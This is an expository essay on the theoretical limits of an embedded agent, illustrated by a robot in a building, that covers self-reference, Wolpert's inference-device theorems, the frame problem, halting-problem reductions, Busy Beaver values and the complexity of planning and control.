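A program can work with its own full text without storing a complete copy of it. Consider the instruction 'Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"'. Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole instruction, because they write the quoted half once without quotation marks and once with them. Kleene proved that for any computable task that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. So a robot's program can count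 its own instructions or simulate its own first hundred steps.

However, a program's text is only part of the robot's state. The rest of the memory contains camera images, half-finished calculations and the model itself. If those contents are too irregular to compress, the robot has no room for a second copy of them. Simulating itself also doesn't let a robot find out sooner what it will do next, because in general the simulation takes at least as long as the action. Two agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs may never finish, because each simulation contains a simulation of the other.

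Another difficulty is that a complete physical description doesn't identify which object is the agent. A list of every atom in the building includes those of a metal object on the second floor, but nothing in the list marks that object as the robot reading it. To know which changes are its own actions, the robot has to connect what it knows from the inside, such as "I am about to send the command to raise my arm", with an event in the physical description. MIRI calls this connection a bridging hypothesis and lists it as one possible approach.

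The full list may also require much less than a complete model. To find out whether an action influences a lamp, the robot only has to know whether the lamp would differ between two courses of action, so it can ignore anything that stays the same in both. Chaos can make influence easier to identify, even though it makes prediction harder. With the description "every molecule of air in this room, from a fraction of a second after I move my arm", the robot can pick out about 10²⁸ variables that it can influence, without simulating any of them. Controlling those variables takes more information. To send one chosen molecule to the left half of the room, the robot would need the details that this description leaves out.

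### What a device cannot conclude

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) derives limits that would hold even for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it is addressing. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others. Both functions take a whole history as input because the device is part of the universe.

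The device infers a variable V if, for each possible value v, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer Y to the question "Is V equal to v?" In every history with that setup, Y is "yes" if V equals v and "no" otherwise. Since the definition does not involve time, it covers observing and remembering as well as predicting.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories. If V is the state of a lamp, it looks like this:

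| History | Setup | Conclusion | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | lit |
| b | 2 | no | lit |
| c | 1 | no | dark |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the conclusion is a correct answer to "Is the lamp lit?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is a correct answer to "Is the lamp dark?" So the device infers the lamp's state. The definition is lenient, because a device can meet it by being right by accident.

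Even by this lenient standard, no device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is the conclusion 'no'?" The correct answer is "yes" exactly when the conclusion is "no". But the device's answer is its conclusion, so the conclusion would have to be "yes" exactly when it is "no", which is impossible.

Suppose somebody asks the robot at 9 o'clock whether a lamp will be lit at noon, and the robot shows its answer on a display. At 11 o'clock a circuit reads the display, and at noon it lights the lamp if the answer was "no" and leaves the lamp dark if the answer was "yes". Whichever answer the robot displays will be wrong. Neither a faster processor nor perfect knowledge of the circuit would help. The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, at least in a limited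 sense, to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

A second robot might correctly predict what the first will display. But if the two combine their results into a single answer, the pair is itself an inference device, and there is again a variable it cannot infer.

The lamp still belongs on the full list. If the robot knows how the circuit works, it knows that displaying "no" will light the lamp and that displaying "yes" will keep it dark. It can choose either, but it cannot correctly announce the result on that display. An agent can therefore be unable to predict a variable, in Wolpert's sense, and still know that it influences the variable and how.

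### Control and other devices

Wolpert extends the framework to control. A device semi-controls a variable if, for each possible value, it has a setup that makes the variable take that value in every history with that setup. In the tables used earlier, this means that each value has a row with that value in every column. To control the variable in Wolpert's stricter sense, the device must also reach a correct conclusion about it. Wolpert adds this condition because he thinks an agent does not fully control a variable if it forces the variable to take a value without knowing which value.

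Wolpert's notion of control is therefore close to known control, but it requires the knowledge to appear in one particular answer. The robot can semi-control the lamp that contradicts its display, but it cannot control that lamp in Wolpert's sense because the display is always wrong about it. Since Wolpert's control implies inference, no device can control its own conclusion.

Wolpert also proves that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other. Devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose the robot and a computer in the caretaker's office were distinguishable and could infer each other. The robot would have a setup in which it correctly answers "Will the computer say yes?", so its answer would match the computer's. The computer would have a setup in which it correctly answers "Will the robot say no?", so its answer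 would be the opposite of the robot's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different.

This limit depends heavily on the demand for certainty. Wolpert gives a probabilistic example in which two distinguishable devices infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, because one pair of setups occurs almost all the time and their questions therefore rarely conflict. The limit is stronger if the setups are statistically independent. If each device also has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies can be at most ¼, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right. For example, both devices could have an accuracy of ½, with each always answering one question about the other correctly and guessing on the remaining one.

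Emulating another device is a stronger ability, which Wolpert calls strong inference. To emulate the computer in the caretaker's office, the robot must be able to put the computer into any setup and correctly answer questions about the conclusion it reaches from there. No two devices can strongly infer each other, so there can be at most one universal device, which Wolpert defines as one that strongly infers every other device and infers every variable in a given collection. The collection has to leave out the universal device's own conclusion, since no device can infer its own conclusion.

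The restriction is even tighter for a physical agent, because a robot a minute from now counts as another device and is a copy of the present one. Wolpert proves that a device can strongly infer a copy of itself only if it has infinitely many possible setups. A finite robot therefore cannot be a universal device if its own future selves are among the devices it has to strongly infer.

### Which variables the limits exclude

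Wolpert concedes that his limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer certain variables, not every possible one. He also proves that, under a mild condition, a single device can infer all the variables in a chosen set. But the device in that proof always answers "no". When asked whether a variable V equals v, it chooses a setup that guarantees V has some other value. A robot could pass the same test by switching the lamp off whenever somebody asks whether it is lit, and then displaying "no". A device that fails Wolpert's test would also fail any stricter one, so his definition is much more useful for proving what a device cannot infer than for showing what it can.

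The theorem guarantees only one exception for each device, even though ten lamps alone have about 10³⁰⁸ yes-or-no variables. The exception matters to an agent mainly because it includes not just the device's own conclusion but also anything that depends on that conclusion in a way that always contradicts it.

Some such variables matter. MIRI gives the example of someone trying to draw an accurate map of a road while the builders are still working on it. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who can predict the opponent's move will choose the move that beats it. In the robot's building, the caretaker might read the robot's forecasts and defy them for fun. The variables most at risk are those that depend on people or machines that respond to the agent's predictions.

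A prediction can be correct even when people respond to it. Suppose the robot forecasts how many people will come to the canteen, and people stay away if they expect a crowd, so that a forecast of f brings 60 − f/2 people. A forecast of 40 is then correct, because 60 − 20 = 40. Wolpert rejects the claim that a prediction can never take account of its own effect, and points out that adaptive control in engineering is already a counterexample. The prediction must be wrong, however, if the robot has to choose between two answers and the world always does the opposite of the one it chooses.

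Probabilities can sometimes help even then. If the caretaker lights the lamp with probability 1 − p whenever the forecast probability is p, a forecast of ½ is correct. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability ⅓ cannot be outguessed. *Embedded World-Models* describes a general version of this idea, called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about agents that can consult the same oracle. It gives a random answer whenever a definite one would lead to a contradiction. Such predictions can therefore be consistent, but agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, so the construction doesn't explain how an embedded agent could compute them.

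### What a system can learn about its own parts

The robot also needs to know what its own sensors can do. "Switch on the lamp if somebody is in the corridor" is a possible action only if the robot can detect a person there, so if it misjudges what its camera can detect, it will also misjudge what it can control. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) argues that no physical system can fully determine by observation what its own sensors can do.

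They consider measuring processes, each of which includes a standard that gives the measurement its meaning. For the robot, this could be the camera together with the circuits that turn its pixels into the report "lamp lit". Their Theorem 1 makes four claims about a finite system S that has a measuring process Q:

- S cannot use Q to determine how many independent parts Q's machinery has, how many bits Q reads, or what output Q gives for every input.
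- S cannot use Q to determine these things about any of its other measuring processes.
- S cannot use Q to determine the number of parts or the complete input-output behaviour of a measuring process in any other system.
- If S consists of two separate parts, neither part can use its measuring processes to determine these two things about the other's.

The proof for Q itself is a counting argument. The machinery that reads and interprets bits has more independent parts than the number of bits it reads, so Q cannot access enough bits to count its own parts. For the other claims, Fields and colleagues argue that one measuring process cannot access everything another reads, and that a system can observe only the boundary of another system, not its inside.

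Under Corollary 1, one part of a system, such as a module meant to supervise the others, cannot act specifically to replace another part's measuring process with one it chooses. Under Corollary 3, any model a physical system has is incomplete, because the system can receive inputs it could not have predicted. Adding sensors or layers of self-monitoring does not make the model complete.

Fields and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as evidence that people have the same limitation. When people explained their own behaviour, they relied on shared theories about what causes such behaviour rather than on knowledge of the actual causes. This fits the theorem but hardly confirms it, since people might be bad at explaining their behaviour for much more ordinary reasons.

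A system whose measuring process cannot count its own parts may still know its own capacities, because writing down a large number takes far fewer bits than there are things to count. The number one million, for example, fits into 20 bits. A camera with a thousand pixels may be unable to inspect all of its million transistors, but it can easily read a label that gives the number.

So a description from outside can supply information that the measuring process could not obtain. Fields and colleagues agree that systems can have models of themselves, but they rule out a system building or testing such a model through its own observations. Dietrich and Fields even give their agent a copy of its complete program, although they call this assumption "enormously generous". It is fairly ordinary for a robot, because the manufacturer has the program and can load a copy into the robot's memory.

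The robot can also test the description, though only partly. If the diagram implies that the camera reports "dark" when the robot covers the lens, the robot can cover the lens and check the report. A wrong report would show a fault in the diagram or the camera. Correct reports would never prove the whole diagram right, since finitely many experiments cannot establish everything that a closed box computes, as Edward Moore proved in 1956. The same limit applies to engineers who test the camera from outside, yet engineers know enough about cameras to build them, repair them and replace their software. The theorem therefore limits complete and certain knowledge, and leaves open how good an agent's partial knowledge of itself could be.

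For the case where the system receives a description, Fields and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So even a robot with the camera's program might be unable to work out what the camera does.

But Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, running on machines with unlimited memory, and the camera is one finite device. Suppose its report depends only on the 20 bits it is currently reading. Those bits have about a million possible combinations, and the robot could follow the diagram for each one and write the results in a table. If the camera reads 1,000 bits, the table has about 10³⁰¹ rows. The robot could never finish that table, so it could learn what it wants to know only if the diagram were regular enough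 to allow a shortcut.

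## Whether any algorithm can list the effects of an action

With unlimited time, the robot could fill in even the camera's 10³⁰¹ rows. But no algorithm can correctly answer every question about the effects of an action, however long it runs. One published argument for this starts from the frame problem.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to represent actions in logic so that a program could work out what would be true after an action. To do this, the program needs more than rules for what each action changes. Given only a rule that a dropped cup ends up on the floor, it can't infer the cup's colour afterwards. It also needs a rule that dropping a thing doesn't change its colour. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* uses a similar example to explain these extra rules, called frame axioms,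 and why there are so many. If a building is described by 200 facts and 30 actions are possible in it, there are 6,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 60 pairs need a rule for how the fact changes, and the other 5,940 need a rule that the fact stays the same.

The traditional solution is to assume that nothing changes unless some action changes it. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) points out that explicit versions of this assumption run into the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every way something might change or fail to change. For example, flipping the switch lights the lamp unless the bulb is broken, the power is off, a mouse has chewed the cable, or something else has gone wrong.

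Dietrich and Fields treat the frame problem as the question of which properties of which objects an agent needs to update after an action. This is close to asking what the action influences, but the agent also has to update things that change for other reasons. After a robot flips a switch, for example, it has to update the time on the clock, which would have moved on anyway.

In the closed form of the problem, the robot knows a finite set of objects and properties and can find an action's effects by enumeration. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the world has finitely many states and each action has a table of the states it can lead to. "Switch off the light" always leaves the lamp off, while the result of "toggle the switch" depends on whether the lamp was lit. To find out what an action influences,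 the robot compares its table with the table for doing nothing. With ten lamps, this takes 1,024 comparisons for each step. In the open form, the robot doesn't know everything the environment contains, so it has no such tables.

### The theorem of Dietrich and Fields

Dietrich and Fields claim that the open frame problem and the halting problem are equally hard. If they are right, no algorithm solves the open frame problem. The agent they describe knows its own program but can observe only part of its environment. It must predict its own next state, which depends on what it observes next, and that depends on the part of the environment it cannot observe.

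The usual way to compare two problems is a reduction, a mechanical procedure that turns every question of one kind into a question of the other kind with the same answer. If the robot could turn every halting question into a question about the effects of an action, a method for finding effects would also solve the halting problem. Showing that the two problems are equally hard also requires a reduction from questions about effects to halting questions.

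Dietrich and Fields argue in both directions, but neither argument is a reduction. In one, they assume that the agent cannot solve the frame problem because part of the environment is hidden from it. The agent then doesn't know the complete state of the world or the complete algorithm that produces the next state, so it cannot tell whether that algorithm halts. They conclude that the agent cannot decide the halting problem. But a halting question includes the program and its input. If a robot can't see the program on the caretaker's computer, it can't tell whether the program will stop, even if the program only prints "hello". Even with a machine that solved the halting problem, the robot would not know what is behind a locked door. The open frame problem, as Dietrich and Fields set it up, therefore includes a difficulty that the halting problem does not have.

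The paper also argues that because its agent stands for any finite agent, no finite agent can decide the halting problem. This is true but proves little, because an agent with fixed memory can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers either, even though multiplication is computable.

In the other direction, they claim that because the halting problem is undecidable, the agent cannot deduce that its next state is not a halting state, even if it is given the complete present state of itself and its environment. But if the agent also has the rule that produces the next state, it only has to apply that rule once. The halting problem is hard because it asks about all future steps, with no limit on their number. If the agent lacks the rule, the obstacle is again missing information.

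Fields and Glazebrook (2023) argue in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem* that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent's method for solving the frame problem will finish, because none can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. This may well be true, but some agents could still have a method that always finishes. Adding two numbers is easy, for example, even though no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program for adding them will finish.

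Dietrich and Fields also appeal to Rice's theorem, and this argument has the same gap. Programs that double a number illustrate the reasoning behind the theorem. Given any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles numbers if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given program doubles numbers would solve the halting problem. Similarly, Dietrich and Fields suppose that some set of programs correctly computes everything an agent must update after an action, and they conclude that no algorithm can determine whether a given program belongs to that set.

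The argument that solvers cannot be recognised in general does not show that there are none. It holds only if some exist, because if no program solved the frame problem, a test could always answer "no" and be right. If solvers do exist, a robot could not rely on a general test to check a program offered as a solver, and would need a proof that this particular program works.

Fields and Glazebrook add a quantum version. Two parts of a system are entangled if they have quantum correlations that separate descriptions of the parts cannot capture. They argue that no finite agent can measure how entangled its environment is, and conclude as a corollary that no finite agent can establish that all the effects of its actions stay within one part of the environment. They define "undecidable" by what a computer with arbitrarily large memory could do, but their proof concerns what an agent can measure.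 A computer given the quantum state of a finite environment could calculate the entanglement to any desired accuracy. The corollary is also open to doubt, because acting on one of two entangled particles does not change the probability of any result of measuring the other, so entanglement alone would not put the second particle on the full list of the action's effects.

Dietrich and Fields mention climate change, antibiotic resistance and Covid-19 as everyday examples of the failure to foresee side effects. These examples don't support the theorem either. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to it.

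### A switch that starts a program

The halting problem reduces to the problem of listing an action's effects. Suppose the computer in the robot's building has as much memory as it needs. A switch starts a program, and a lamp lights if and only if that program halts. The robot knows all the wiring, the program's complete text and the program's input. It can flip the switch or leave it alone.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, the lamp stays dark forever. If it flips the switch, the lamp lights at some time if and only if the program halts. The switch therefore influences the variable "the lamp lights at some time" if and only if the program halts.

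Now suppose an algorithm could determine, from a description of any such building, whether the switch influences the lamp. Anyone could then find out whether a program halts by giving the algorithm a description of a building whose computer runs that program. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so no such algorithm exists.

Turing's result resembles the lamp that contradicts the robot's display. If a program H could always determine whether a program halts, one could write another program that runs H on its own text, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. This second program would run forever if H output "halts" and stop if H output "runs forever", so H would be wrong about it.

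The reduction holds even though the robot knows the complete starting state and every rule, whereas the argument about hidden parts of the environment depends on ignorance of the facts. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar construction for a question about learning agents. In its environment, an agent observes each step of a running program, does nothing until the program stops, and then takes a special "halt" action. Deciding whether this agent ever behaves differently from one that always does nothing is again the halting problem.

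### Confirming an influence and ruling one out

If the program halts, the robot can find that out by flipping the switch and waiting for the lamp to light. But if the lamp is still dark after a year, the program may still halt or may run forever.

The same applies to a panel of infinitely many switches, each starting a different program with its own lamp. The robot can simulate one step of program 1, then the next step of program 1 and the first of program 2, then a step of each of the first three, and so on. Whenever a program halts, the robot adds its lamp to a list. Every lamp that the switches influence eventually gets onto the list, so in this weak sense an algorithm can list the effects of the robot's actions. But the robot has no general way to tell whether a lamp that isn't on the list yet will ever be added.

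No algorithm can list all the lamps that the switches do not influence. If one could, the robot could solve the halting problem by running it alongside the algorithm that lists the lamps the switches do influence, and waiting to see which list a given lamp appeared on.

The robot can often prove that a particular switch has no effect, for example if the program just repeats one instruction. Other cases are as hard as famous problems in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers one after another and halt if it finds a counterexample. A switch that starts this program influences the lamp if and only if the conjecture is false.

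A program can also search for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halt if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove that the search will go on forever, assuming ZF is consistent. A robot that believed only what ZF proves could then never conclude that the switch has no effect on the lamp, even though it has none. The program need not be very complicated. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* reports that the smallest known version had 748 states by the end of May 2016 and 215 in October 2026. (A state is roughly one line of instructions for a very simple computer.)

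Waiting can confirm an influence only if the difference shows up at some definite time. Suppose the program runs forever and makes the lamp blink whenever it finds two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved, the switch influences whether the lamp blinks infinitely often. Watching the lamp could not settle this, because any number of blinks and any period of darkness would be consistent with either answer.

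### How long the robot would have to wait

The robot could rule out an influence by waiting if it knew a deadline after which the program would never halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the best possible deadline for each size of program. He used Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. In the basic version, each cell of the tape holds 0 or 1. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Radó's deadline, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes before halting, if it starts on a tape full of zeros.

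The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. So if the building's computer runs a five-state machine at a million steps per second and the lamp is still dark after 48 seconds, the robot can conclude that it will stay dark.

Ruling out halting can be much harder than confirming it, as the history of this number shows. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that takes 47,176,870 steps in 1989, and a computer can confirm that it halts by running it. Proving that no five-state machine halts later than that took until 2024. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, of which about 48 million halt and 133 million never do. Thirteen of the machines that never halt needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before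 it settles into a loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine. The proof-checking program Coq verified the result, and volunteers completed a second version of the proof for another checker, Lean, in July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

For six states, only a lower bound is known. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the record, found in June 2025, as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, from a machine whose table has only 12 entries. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that 10↑↑4 already has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The record is built from three towers of tens. The first is about eight tens high, its value is the height of the second, and the value of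 the second is the height of the third.

The true value of S(6) may be larger still, and finding it may require new mathematics. One six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts if the odd numbers so far ever come to more than twice the even ones. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of this at less than one in 10^200,000,000, assuming that odd and even numbers turn up like the results of coin tosses. Nobody has proved that it won't happen, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a similar rule. A robot whose switch started Antihydra could be almost certain that the switch had no effect on the lamp. That would be enough for nearly any purpose, but it wouldn't be a proof.

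At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki counted 608 undecided six-state machines, treating equivalent machines as one. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly in hope, that S(6) will never be proved. Allen Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because the robot could then use S(n) as a deadline to solve the halting problem. A computable function that was always at least as large as S(n) would also work as a deadline, so no such function exists. The robot therefore cannot, in general, use a program's length to calculate how long it would need to wait.

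### Finite memory, fixed horizons and a finite universe

No real building contains a computer with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. For any one finite computer, an algorithm can therefore determine whether the switch influences the lamp. The undecidability result applies only to the class of all such buildings, with no limit on their computers' memory.

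This objection is correct, but it may not help the robot much. With 300 bits of memory, which is less than 40 bytes, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and running that many steps at a billion per second would take about 6 × 10⁷³ years. The robot would need a shortcut, as with the camera's table.

A fixed horizon makes the question decidable even if the computer's memory is unlimited. If only effects within the next hour count and the computer takes a billion steps per second, the robot has to follow at most 3.6 × 10¹² steps of the program. More generally, if the world follows known computable rules from a known, finitely described state, the robot can simulate each of finitely many actions up to the horizon and compare the results. The question of the full list, as stated at the outset, includes a horizon, so undecidability does not prevent the robot from answering it in such a world. An engineer could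 impose a horizon physically with a timer that cuts the computer's power after an hour.

The difficulty returns if the robot's horizon must be late enough that nothing it does now could make a new difference afterwards. No algorithm can compute such a horizon for every program with unlimited memory. Someone who buries toxic waste has a practical reason to ask whether it will ever leak, but would probably accept an answer that covers the next hundred thousand years.

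The universe may also be finite. If it can hold only n bits, it has no room for an endless tape, and the record-holding six-state machine could never finish its run. A computer that could go through up to 2ⁿ states could then, in principle, decide every question about influence. But that computer could not be part of the universe it was examining, because counting to 2ⁿ takes more than n bits and an embedded agent has fewer than n.

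## How hard the question is in a finite, known world

Suppose the building is finite, including its computers, and the robot has the complete wiring diagram and a fixed time horizon. Then every question about influence is decidable, but working out whether even one switch affects one lamp can take longer than the universe has existed.

### One switch and one formula

Suppose a lamp lights if the robot's switch is up and the caretaker's three switches, A, B and C, meet these conditions:

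- At least one of A and B is up.
- If A is up, C is up.
- If B is up, C is up.

With A down and B and C up, all the conditions hold and the robot can turn the lamp on and off, so it influences the lamp. If we add the condition that C is down, the conditions contradict each other, because at least one of A and B has to be up, and so C has to be up too. None of the eight settings then meets all the conditions, so the robot's switch never affects the lamp, even though no wire is broken.

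Any logical formula can take the place of these conditions. The robot's switch then influences the lamp if and only if some setting of the caretaker's switches makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, so a fast method for finding out what a switch influences would also solve satisfiability quickly. This makes the influence question NP-hard. It is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because the robot can quickly check a proof of any "yes" answer, namely a setting of the caretaker's switches for which the lamp is lit when the robot's switch is up and dark when it is down.

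Nobody knows a method that gives a short proof in every case where the robot's switch has no influence on the lamp. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with a² + b² = c². Suppose the caretaker has one switch per number, up for red and down for blue, and the formula requires a colouring that avoids this. The robot's switch then has no influence on the lamp, and the computer's proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. With only 7,824 numbers, a suitable colouring exists, so the switch does influence the lamp, and the colouring that proves this fits into less than a kilobyte.

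If the robot can see how the caretaker's switches are set, it can learn whether its own switch matters now by evaluating the formula once. The question is hard because the robot may have to consider the full range of possible settings, including ones the caretaker has never used.

### How long a search takes

If a robot doesn't know how 50 on-off switches are set, it has about 10¹⁵ combinations to check, which takes 13 days at a billion per second. With 100 switches, it needs about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A processor a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more switches in the same time. Seeing some of the settings helps much more, because if the robot can see 90 of the 100, only 1,024 combinations remain, and it can check those in about a microsecond.

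Random sampling also helps if the switch matters often enough. If it matters in one of every million settings, ten million random tries, which take a hundredth of a second, will almost certainly include such a setting. So the hard cases are those in which the switch matters very rarely, such as in one setting out of 2¹⁰⁰.

The robot could reasonably ignore such cases if all settings were equally likely, but people don't set switches at random. A caretaker who knows the one setting that connects the robot's switch to the lamp may use it every day.

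Known control takes even longer to establish than influence. Suppose the robot has 50 switches of its own and wants a single setting of them that lights the lamp whatever the caretaker does with the other 50. Following the wires once is no longer enough to check a proposed setting. Trying the caretaker's settings takes up to 13 days for each of the 10¹⁵ proposals. Researchers believe this kind of question is harder than any in NP but easier than the PSPACE-complete ones.

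### Long plans and hidden facts

If the lamps also affect one another over time, the building is a Boolean network. Biologists use these networks as simplified models of cells, in which each gene is on or off and a logical rule determines its next state from the current states of other genes. Tatsuya Akutsu and colleagues proved in 2007 that finding inputs that bring such a network to a desired state is NP-hard.

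When the horizon is short, the robot can check a plan by simulating it, but some plans are too long to simulate. Suppose 50 numbered lamps are dark and each has a button that works only if all the lower-numbered lamps are lit. Pressing the button lights its lamp and turns off all the lower-numbered ones. From the all-dark start, the robot needs one press to light lamp 1, two to light lamp 2 and four to light lamp 3. Lighting lamp 50 takes 2⁴⁹ presses, or about 18 million years at one per second.

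Computer scientists call this kind of problem propositional planning. The world consists of yes-or-no facts, and each action requires some facts to be true and changes others. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that determining whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) reports the same difficulty for other worlds with a short description and a vast number of states.

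PSPACE limits memory but not time, and with the 50 lamps, a method that uses much less memory can take much longer. The robot could record every state it finds it can reach in a table of 2⁵⁰ bits, about 140 terabytes, and finish in less than two years at a billion steps per second. It could instead guess the state halfway through the plan and check each half the same way, down to single steps. This takes only about 2,500 bits, because the robot can reuse the memory from one half for the other, but it may require more than 10⁷⁶⁷ checks.

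The same applies to a switch that starts a program on a computer with n bits of memory and lights a lamp if the program halts. Determining whether such programs halt is PSPACE-complete, so the robot should not expect a general shortcut that avoids running them.

These results don't rule out a fast method, since nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. For some worlds that involve chance, however, no fast method exists. Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe a result of Christos Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on networks of queues in which a controller decides which customers to serve and where to send them next. A network of n queues has at least 2ⁿ states, since each queue can be either empty or not. Any algorithm that finds the best decisions in all such networks provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

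Hidden facts make planning harder even when the world has few states. Suppose the building has n states, the robot knows the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and it wants the best plan for n steps:

- If the robot always sees the current state, it can find the best plan quickly.
- If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. A plan is just a list of n actions, which is easy to check.
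- If it sees part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because the plan needs a reply to every possible sequence of observations.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning under partial observation is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. No algorithm can determine, for every building with finitely many states, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. This is possible even though the states are finite, because the robot has to keep track of how likely each state is, and probabilities can take infinitely many values. For example, if each press of a button lights a dark lamp with probability ½, the probability that the lamp is lit goes from ½ to ¾, ⅞ and so on.

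Influence is much easier to determine here. If the robot's first action changes the probability that the lamp will be lit after some later sequence of actions, it does so for some sequence of fewer than n further actions, and the robot can find such a sequence quickly with linear algebra, much as in Kalman's test. The robot may therefore be able to find out that an action matters in a building where no algorithm can compute how much the robot could achieve.

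### Results from control theory

Control engineers have asked similar questions about systems whose variables are numbers:

| System | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with inputs of any size | Can the agent get from every state to every other? | Fast, with Kalman's test |
| Linear, with inputs confined to a bounded region | Can the agent get from one given state to another? | At least as hard as the Positivity Problem, which is unsolved |
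| A class of bilinear systems | Is the system accessible? | Fast |
| The same class of bilinear systems | Is the system controllable? | NP-hard |
| Linear on each side of a boundary, without inputs | Does every state approach zero? | NP-hard |
| Linear on each side of a boundary, with one input | Can the agent bring every state to zero? | Undecidable |
| Linear, but with every value cut off at 0 and 1, without inputs | Does a given state ever reach zero? | Undecidable |

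Real motors have a maximum power, so the second row is more realistic than the first. Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* that the fast methods for linear systems depend on inputs having no size limit. A general method for bounded inputs would also solve the Positivity Problem, which asks whether all the terms of a sequence are at least zero when each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones. For example, if each term is twice the last minus three times the one before, a sequence that starts 1, 1 has −1 as its third term, so the answer is no. Mathematicians have a method for sequences in which each term depends on at most five earlier ones, but they have been looking for a general method since the 1970s without finding one.

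Fijalkow and colleagues do give a method for bounded inputs that works if the system settles down when left alone and meets a further condition on its eigenvalues. The robot can also confirm that a state is reachable by checking whether one step is enough, then two, then three. But it may have no way to confirm that a state is unreachable, just as there may be no way to confirm that a program will never halt.

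In a bilinear system, an input can multiply the state as well as add to it, as when opening a valve lets out more water the fuller the tank is. A system is accessible if the agent can reach a whole region of states, however small, and controllable if it can reach every state. A room with a heater but no cooling is accessible but not controllable, because the robot can raise the temperature to any level but cannot lower it. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1988 that, for a class of bilinear systems, accessibility is easy to determine but determining controllability is NP-hard. Here too, the robot may easily find out that it can reach a whole region of states, which is closer to influence, and still not know whether it can reach every state.

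### A system with two regions

The undecidability result for a system with one input and two regions comes from *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1997). The construction amounts to a two-position lever that determines which of two matrices multiplies the list of variables at each step. The agent wants to bring all the variables to zero.

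Suppose there are two variables. With the lever up, the second becomes zero and the first stays the same. With the lever down, the two swap values. Starting from (5, 8), moving the lever up, down and up gives (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0). The same moves bring any starting state to zero, because multiplying their matrices in that order gives the zero matrix. In general, the agent can bring every state to zero if and only if some sequence of the two matrices multiplies to zero. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is called the mortality problem, and no algorithm can do this for all pairs of matrices.

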